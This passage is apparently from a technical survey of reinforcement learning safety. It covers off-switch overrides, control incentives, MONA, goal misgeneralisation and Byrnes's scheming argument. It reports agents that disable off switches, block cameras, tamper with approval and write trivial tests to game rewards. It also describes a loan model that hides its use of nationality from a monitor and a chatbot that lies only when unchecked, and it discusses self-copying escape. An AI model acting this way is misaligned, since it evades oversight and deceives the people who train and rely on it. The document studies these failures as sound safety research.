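An agent that chose the real task and always worked properly would average 1.8. The first three algorithms happened to start with that policy because of how the program broke ties, and training lowered their returns. Evolution strategies needed far more data, but found a policy that behaved well under inspection and badly otherwise. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low returns, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

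The other two experiments use small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, the agent has to pass a square where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time, unless it first detours to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but then random moves, mostly away from the goal, replace 90% of the agent's actions.

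| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the override, so they left the off switch alone but also drank the whisky. They estimated the value of each action as if the agent would always execute the moves it chose, even after drinking.

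The number of runs per algorithm in these two worlds is 15 in the paper's graphs but 10 in its appendix. According to the appendix, each algorithm's final policies agreed across all runs. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is the least secure because individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused the switching.

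*AI Safety Gridworlds* had linked the difference to whether a method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about its current policy, but it ignores overrides as Q-learning does.

### Which action to log

A designer using Q-learning can choose between the two responses by choosing which action to record in the training log. If the log records the executed action, the agent learns to ignore the override. If it records the action the agent chose, the agent learns to take the override into account, as part of how the environment responds to that choice.

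If the log recorded the chosen action when the guard was at the entrance, "go in" would have a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 instead of 8. Walking up to the guard would then be worth 2.5, and the Q-learning courier would use the side door. The designer should therefore log the executed action when a person stops the robot, and the chosen action when a worn wheel makes it turn the wrong way. The same robot can experience both kinds of override, so the log has to record the cause of each one.

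Logging the action the agent chose turns an override into an ordinary transition only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state. The first experiment did not meet this condition, because the supervisor intervened in the real task based on what the policy did in the simulated one.

Suppose a permanent shield always replaces the courier robot's short route with the long one. If the log records the executed action, the short route keeps its starting value because the robot never takes it. If the log records the chosen action, both routes are worth 4 and the robot has no preference. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each replacement, the short route is worth 3, and a frozen policy will take the long route even after someone removes the shield.

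Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested these options on a simulated quadrotor drone in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using five versions of common algorithms and ten runs of each. Logging the chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it beat the average of agents trained without any safety mechanism. Logging the executed action lowered performance when the mechanism replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, but seemed to help when it substituted the closest safe action. They add that, in theory, logging the executed action suits off-policy methods better, because on-policy methods assume that the data come from their own policy.

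For an off switch, however, a low number of interventions would be a poor measure of success, because an agent can also avoid interventions by disabling the switch. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its bad actions.

### Training an agent to avoid interventions

Some researchers deliberately use interventions as the training signal, giving the agent a reward of −1 whenever a person steps in and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this signal often leaves the task undefined. In its example, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never coming near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away.

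The signal works well if the supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, because only one policy then avoids every intervention. A supervisor who reacts only to serious mistakes leaves many policies that do, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise the agent for moving away from an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that already does part of the task:

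$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D\big(\pi(s_t), \pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D$ measures the difference between the two policies, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. With this addition, the lander completed its task, and the method improved on the earlier policy across a broad range of supervisors. But under this objective the courier would still have an incentive to use the side door, since nobody intervenes there.

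### Policy-gradient methods

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store a separate value for each state and action. Many current systems instead use policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which directly adjust the probabilities a neural network assigns to actions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

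Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, worked out what happens when a fixed outside policy takes over completely at certain steps. The outside policy does not depend on the agent's parameters, so those steps drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla J \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\,:\,\text{no override}} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

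The agent learns nothing directly from steps where someone overrides its action, so its policy may stay unreliable in those situations. A common remedy is to also train the agent to imitate the replacement actions.

This does not make the agent indifferent to overrides, because the advantage $A_t$ usually depends on the rewards that follow a step, including those after a later override. When the guard sends the courier round, the step from the desk towards the front entrance is credited with a return of only 2, so the agent starts to favour the side door. A policy-gradient agent of this kind probably behaves more like empirical Sarsa than like Q-learning. If the program logs the chosen action instead, the agent can also learn to avoid the override at the step where it happens.

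Langlois and Everitt report only one direct comparison, and it suggests that neither description is complete. They gave agents three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The three table-based methods always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies averaged 0.55 by learning to favour the worst action, so that the override usually picked the best one. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost equally between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

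In soft actor-critic, which trains a policy and a value network together, much can depend on which policy supplies the next action in the training update. Ma and colleagues use a language model to correct the agent's actions early in training, and they store the executed action. In their convergence proof, the next action comes from the mixture of agent and supervisor, as in empirical Sarsa, but in their formula for training the networks, it comes from the agent's own policy, as in virtual Sarsa. They were trying to speed up learning and did not test whether the agent came to avoid or seek corrections.

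### Overrides after training

A frozen policy doesn't learn from an override, but if the policy has a memory, the override can still change how it acts. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that remember earlier observations because their sensors show only part of the traffic. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system is in control, the drone's memory keeps updating, but with observations from a flight path its policy did not choose. When the policy takes over again, its memory holds less usable information about the task, and the risk of a collision rises.

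Conrad and colleagues built three networks that receive information about the interruption and either process it separately or use it to filter what enters memory. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network, and flew just as well without interruptions. A designer who plans to override an agent that has memory should therefore also test what the agent does in the minutes after it gets control back.

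## Rewarding approved steps instead of results

Q-learning gives an agent no reason to avoid a supervisor if the supervisor's overrides never enter the learning target. A designer can similarly remove other incentives by changing what the training signal depends on. The courier robot switches off the lamp because the camera's record affects its total reward. If its reward for touching the switch depended only on a supervisor's opinion of that step, an empty record would not increase that reward.

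### Control incentives

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation affect which others. It has nodes for the agent's decision, for its utility (here, the reward) and for everything else that matters, and each arrow stands for a direct effect. For the courier with the camera, two of the paths are

$$\text{decision} \to \text{lamp} \to \text{record} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{decision} \to \text{vase} \to \text{record} \to \text{reward}$$

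Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define a control incentive. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\right]$$

The right side is the utility the agent expects from its best policy. The left side is the utility it would expect if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under $d$. The courier robot's best policy, switching off the lamp and taking the short route, earns 6. If the record alone were as it would be with the lamp on, the same trip would earn 10 − 4 − (0.2 × 20) = 2, so the robot has a control incentive over the record. If the vase alone were as it would be on the long route, the trip would still earn 6, because the vase doesn't affect the record when the lamp is off, so the robot has no control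 incentive over the vase.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, but a path shows only that some choice would, as the vase illustrates. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know which variables affect which others.

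Ward and colleagues distinguish intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. But on their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility. Cutting every path through a variable therefore removes the agent's reason to influence it on purpose.

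Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making users more predictable. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate, previously trained model predicts. Changes in a user's opinions then don't affect the reward, but the system is still rewarded for finding posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions.

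### Ignoring one path, or asking about another action

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent then maximises the utility it would get if the delicate variables $Z$ developed as they would under some default action $\bar a$:

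$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. The new agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. It won't use the person as a means to the higher reward, but if a random exploratory move pushes them in anyway, it will take advantage of the accident by switching to the short path.

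Removing the incentive does not always prevent the harm. In a simulated recommender system, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Designers also need a simulator or strong assumptions to estimate what would have happened to the delicate variables over several steps.

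An agent trained on a supervisor's approval may similarly be able to tamper with that approval. Suppose the courier robot can press a button on the supervisor's tablet that adds 5 to the supervisor's score. The supervisor would give −1 for pressing the button and 2 for carrying the parcel. With ordinary training, pressing the button earns −1 + 5 = 4, so the robot learns to press it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$, and it learns only from the answer $\tilde d$:

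$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Suppose the robot presses the button half the time. Tampering then raises the average answer about each action by 2.5. Pressing the button averages 1.5 and carrying the parcel averages 4.5, so carrying the parcel still averages 3 more. In simulated three-dimensional environments, standard agents tampered, while agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did their tasks well.

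The proof assumes that tampering shifts all the answers equally. A robot that could raise only the scores for pressing buttons would still gain by doing so. The proof also assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to judge each action's long-term consequences. The experiments used an artificial approval signal that met this condition.

### Step-by-step feedback for language models

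Developers of language models faced the same choice between judging results and judging steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. Outcome-based training used only the final answer, while process-based training used people's written solutions or their judgements of each step. All the models had 70 billion parameters and made 96 attempts at each problem. The answer was then selected by a vote or by a reward model, a second network that scores solutions.

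| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model (final answers) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model (final answers) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | Reward model (final answers) | 12.7% | 3.4% |
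| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | Reward model (steps) | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but rewarding only the final answer led to far more correct answers with bad reasoning. The last column is noisy because raters often disagreed. In the first row, the figure is 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

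The reward models in the last two rows did about equally well, although one had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this model's scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, but they warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of reward model on harder, competition-style problems and found that the one trained on steps was better at picking out correct solutions.

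Training on results remains common in 2026. GRPO, the widely used method that Girgis and colleagues adapted, compares the rewards of complete answers. Scoring the steps also improves safety less than it might seem to. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who reward individual steps often still use ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The agent then learns steps that look good and also lead to high rewards later, including rewards it should not get.

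### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right] \right)$$

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, drops the sum over future rewards and adds an overseer's forecast:

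$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is what the agent earns immediately from a step. The approval reward $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to. Because the optimisation is short-sighted, any foresight must come from the overseer. This arrangement suits a model-free agent.

In the courier example, we can treat the lamp as one step and the choice of route as the next. Ordinary Q-learning gives switching off the lamp a value of −1 + 7 = 6, because the short route earns 7 in the dark, and leaving it on a value of 4. Under MONA, a supervisor who sees no use in a dark corridor gives both choices an approval of 0. The supervisor does not need to know about the camera to do this. Switching off the lamp is then worth −1 and leaving it on is worth 0, so the robot leaves it on.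 With the lamp on, the short route is worth 3 and the long route 4, so the robot takes the long route.

The protection fails if the supervisor approves of the step for another reason. If saving electricity earns an approval of 2, switching off the lamp is worth 1. The robot then switches it off and takes the short route, which scores higher in the dark.

Farquhar and colleagues used the path criterion to prove that when a MONA agent takes a step, it has a control incentive over the step's immediate result, instantaneous reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over later states and rewards too. The proof follows from tracing the arrows in the diagram, because no later reward counts towards the utility of the present step. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a poor step look promising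 to the person rating it.

### Writing tests, deciding loans and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, looking for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward.

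In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. The task represents situations in which people rely on an AI system to help define success. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

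After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but it did much worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent kept improving on those tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

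The result depends partly on the scorer. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan objected that trivial tests are also correct, so a scorer that checked only correctness would give a MONA agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner, who worked on the study, replied that the scoring model probably also gave fuller tests slightly higher scores, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. MONA therefore needs an overseer who scores the first step of a hack at least slightly lower than an honest step, even without recognising the hack.

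The second task was to decide loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether their income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

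The ordinary agent scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the decision that would earn the reward. This would not affect the score of an agent that decides by income and expenses, but an agent that decides by nationality would change its decisions and lose reward. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent's score barely changed, and it had stayed close to the best score possible without information about nationality.

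The monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third task used a four-by-four grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and keep pushing boxes in. The approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended.

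An agent that received this approval and looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box. As the researchers let it optimise over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera. Without approval, a very short-sighted agent could not do the task. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When MONA started from a policy that always blocked the camera, training removed this behaviour. This suggests that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the trick.

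### Approval based on simulated results

An overseer could try to improve the approval by simulating the rest of the task and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality and, as before, changing the nationality lowered the score.

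The new approval restored the path that MONA removes, because the summary affected the simulated decision, which affected the reward now used as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it could influence the frozen model instead. The same would happen with the courier. If the supervisor simulated the trip with a frozen robot that takes the higher-reward route, switching off the lamp would get an approval of 7 and leaving it on would get 4. Even after subtracting 1 for the extra step, switching it off would score higher, with 6 against 4.

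Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. Asking how useful the step would be to the agent is less restrictive, and they expect it to be the right choice in many cases. A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high reward and bid up its score without anyone asking whether the reward is deserved. The method that depends most on results is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer lets the agent finish the task and gives it the actual rewards.

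People can also make this mistake when they imagine an outcome. Filan described an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about an AI system that is writing a book. The overseer reads the opening, imagines a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda. Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Filan concluded that the dangerous overseer is one who foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step because of it, and one who also foresees the method will object.

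### Learned approval

The camera experiment used approval calculated from an ideal policy, which a real designer would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with approval from trained classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to reward hacking, and the difference between the two was the reward.

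| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

These figures do not come from comparable runs. Heath took the first two rows from the original researchers' released data, which covers about a million training steps. The last row comes from a pilot of 1,536 steps. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, and notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The pilot therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe, or that it has to be this weak. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to be able to recognise the hack.

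### What the designer gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see the point of the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A program trained on human players' approval might never have learned it. Filan thought the example was less clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player.

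Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the return an expert would get after the step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it may pick a first step that the expert would not have thought of. Lindner made a similar point about research, where recognising a good proposal is easier than coming up with one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this is enough. He argues that an agent gets much of its capability from trying things and learning from the results, including things that nobody could have approved in advance. If so, rewarding only approved steps would limit agents most on the new and difficult problems for which people most want capable agents, and developers who trained on results would gain an advantage. Neither the theorem nor the experiments resolves this objection. The theorem guarantees only the expert's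 level of performance. In the experiments, MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, but in a task where the measured reward was wrong and people already knew what a good program looked like.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, so the researchers had to penalise long programs to discourage this. A chatbot can likewise flatter its user in a single reply. The designer should therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but smaller steps leave more of the planning to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them. However, they advised against combining a monitor's penalty with ordinary training over many steps unless developers can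 accept an agent that learns to hide its reasoning.

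## Why rewarding good conduct may not produce good aims

MONA changes which later results an agent has a reason to pursue, but it still trains the agent by scoring its actions. Two agents with different aims can act identically throughout training and earn the same scores, then behave differently in situations not included in training.

### A wrong reward and a wrong aim

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, describes two ways training can go wrong. The reward may reinforce conduct the designer did not want, as when the courier robot gains by switching off the lamp. Or the reward may be right, but the agent may learn an aim that only happens to fit it, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

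Suppose the office replaces the camera with one that also sees in the dark, and still charges the robot 20 for every breakage. Switching off the lamp no longer helps, so the short route is worth 3 and the long route 4, and the robot learns to take the long route. Then somebody moves the vase to the long route, where the robot is just as likely to break it. The long route is now worth 4 − 4 = 0 and the short route 7. Because its policy is frozen, the robot still takes the long route and breaks a vase on one trip in five. The reward was correct before and after the move, but the robot had learned to avoid the short route, which spared the vase only while the vase was there.

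In the best-known early demonstration, published in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it for the wrong goal.

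Byrnes explains why this matters more for agents that plan. Such an agent usually judges a plan by its learned value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. The value function matches the reward in familiar situations but can differ from it in new ones. The next reward will correct most mistakes, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent out of the laboratory or to edit the reward function. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would feel rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their reward to match what they value.

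### Reward as a cause, not a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent acts on the resulting habits. In Turner's view, people tend to mistakenly picture the agent as wanting reward.

The basic policy-gradient rule makes the point clearer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

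The return $G$ sets how strongly the update raises the probability of the action the agent took. The policy receives only the state, so the update rule doesn't require it to represent $G$, let alone pursue it. A robot that earned rewards for putting rubbish away will tend to put rubbish away, but it need not care about the button that delivers the rewards. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for something close to passing on their genes, even though most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

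Turner returned to the argument in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), an experiment with language models, and limited the claim to model-free learning. Oliver Daniels replied that researchers were already discussing agents that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. The two disagree more about whether the mechanism was a new idea than about the mechanism itself.

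The argument does not rule out an agent that seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several aims that would all earn close to the highest reward in training. An agent might want reward for the current episode, a high return on only its current action, or influence over how the developer's AI behaves after deployment. It might also have some other long-term goal and earn reward only as a means to it, or have no single aim and rely on many narrow habits. All of these produce nearly the same conduct, so which one emerges must depend on something else, such as how simple each aim is.

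These aims carry different risks. If developers honestly offered an agent control of its own reward in a sealed test, one that cares only about the present episode might set the reward to its maximum, and the developers would notice. An agent that wants influence after deployment would pass up the reward to protect its chance of being deployed. Redwood Research warns that training away the visible misbehaviour could therefore favour aims that are harder to detect.

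*Physics of RL* models mathematically when training would select for reasoning about the reward. In a simplified version of the model, on 1% of attempts an agent thinks about how the grader will score it. It succeeds on 90% of those attempts and 60% of the others. Each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, so the odds that the agent thinks about the grader grow by half in every round of training. After 12 rounds, it does so on 57% of attempts. But if its success rate on the other attempts reaches 90% early on, the growth stops.

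In the full model, habits and skills also carry over from one task to another. Thinking about the grader may help on many tasks, while a trick for one puzzle helps only with similar puzzles. The model predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. It also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an agent that thinks about the grader, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. The prediction still needs to be tested in experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

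### "Do not lie" and "do not get caught lying"

Byrnes thinks a large class of rewards will eventually produce agents with bad aims. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. This covers almost every reward in the technical literature, including a game score and a model trained on people's ratings. An agent "schemes" if it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm.

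The problem is that a punishment for lying is, in practice, a punishment for lies that somebody detects. Consider the sales chatbot again. Suppose each false delivery date brings in an extra reward of 2, the firm checks 30% of conversations, and a lie costs 20 if the firm finds it. If the chatbot can tell which conversations the firm will check, three policies are open to it:

| Policy | Calculation | Average reward |
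|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 |
| Always lie | 2 − (0.3 × 20) | −4 |
| Lie only when nobody will check | 0.7 × 2 | 1.4 |

Raising the penalty to 200 makes constant lying much worse but does not affect the selective liar.

If the chatbot can't tell which conversations the firm checks, however, honesty earns the most. Suppose instead that it sometimes mistakes a checked conversation for a safe one, and that the firm checks 5% of the conversations that look safe to it. A lie in one of those is worth 2 − (0.05 × 20) = 1 on average, so the chatbot still lies. Any penalty above 40 would make it honest, because lying would then be too risky.

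Byrnes argues that an agent can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and that no overseer will catch every violation, especially in borderline cases. The rewards therefore always fit "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them", but only sometimes fit "follow the rules". A capable agent will learn the version that better predicts its rewards. It might start by leaving out a minor detail and end up actively hiding its violations.

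Byrnes expects this tendency to spread to far more serious conduct. An agent that secretly copied itself onto the internet would have an ally with money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal. Byrnes claims only that the agent would want to do this if it were sure of escaping detection, not that it would get the chance. The argument mainly concerns future agents that learn and plan somewhat as human brains do, but it would also apply to language models if most of their abilities came from reinforcement learning.

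*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) supports one part of this reasoning with a formal result about language models that learn from an automatic checker, called a verifier, which sometimes accepts wrong answers. If two accounts of which answers are correct both fit everything the verifier reported, training would run identically under either. A monitor that sees only the training record would therefore reach the same verdict under both, and would be wrong under at least one. Recording more of the training, including the model's parameters and gradients, doesn't help. The designer needs some evidence of correctness from outside the verifier.

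### Objections to Byrnes's argument

One could tempt the agent with fake opportunities, known as honeypots, and punish it whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they change what an agent wants. A prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. The failures taught the prisoner which escapes do not work. An agent could similarly learn to recognise honeypots and still want to take real opportunities.

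Another reply is that training should favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. Byrnes answers that existing agents learn exceptions when these predict reward. In Pac-Man, an agent can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

Byrnes also considers better overseers, such as a classifier trained on many labelled examples. It could judge conduct more widely than people can, but an agent that can fool people can probably fool a classifier. Paul Christiano has proposed a reward function that becomes more capable as the agent does. Byrnes concedes this might stop an agent from sliding far towards deception, but thinks the overseer would still miss something.

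A critic in the comments finds this one-sided, because Byrnes assumes a near-perfect deceiver and a flawed overseer. The overseer can miss some things as long as the agent can't systematically exploit it, though that is still a demanding standard. People could start with a trustworthy human overseer and use each generation of trustworthy assistants to help oversee the next.

The same critic points out that rewards cover a limited period. If developers judge an agent on an hour's work, a plan to gain power over several years brings no extra reward, so training does not favour it. The critic therefore thinks Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it will. Another commenter expects the period to grow, because many valuable tasks take months or years. Byrnes replies that planning agents can care about results much further in the future than anything in their training, just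 as a ten-year-old can have a thirty-year career plan.

Training on human feedback has not obviously produced language models that want to take over the world. Byrnes, writing in 2025, attributes this partly to the weakness of that training, since most of a model's abilities came from predicting text beforehand. Training with automatic checkers worries Byrnes more, because it had already produced models that lie and cheat. Byrnes doesn't count obvious lies as evidence of scheming, though. Developers have the means and the incentive to remove such lies, but a careful schemer would avoid any misbehaviour that developers could easily see.

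Developers could also keep the agent too limited to form such plans. Byrnes's main objection to this, as to MONA, is that the resulting agent might not be capable enough to be useful.

Only one step of the argument is true by definition: if a reward depends on visible conduct alone, then two agents with the same visible conduct get the same reward. The rest depends on facts that researchers could in principle measure:

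- how often a profitable violation gets past an overseer about as capable as the agent;
- how well the agent can tell when nobody is checking;
- whether an agent that gets away with small violations comes to want large ones;
- whether an agent plans beyond the period that its rewards covered.

Byrnes's case for a spread from small violations to large ones rests largely on an analogy with a child who enjoys climbing trees and so would like to go to outer space. Experiments with language models give more direct evidence on how training generalises, though none of those below shows the kind of scheming Byrnes describes.

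### Clean results that still teach hacking

In their perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. They used programming problems with an incorrect test case. A model could write an honest solution or cheat by adding a special case just to pass the incorrect test.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged cheating. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining cheats. Then they removed the prompt and trained the model to produce these honest answers, along with the written reasoning that led to them. The trained model cheated more than before, even on problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

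The reasoning in the 146 training examples may explain why. It mentioned a test case in 50% of them and an intention to pass the tests in 32%, although every final answer was honest. Turner takes this as support for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. Training on these examples had taught the model to think about how to pass the tests, and this habit sometimes led it to cheat.

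The automatic judge might also have missed a few dishonest answers. Azarbal checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three. The effect had also appeared in an earlier multiple-choice version, where the honest option was known in advance, so no judge was needed.

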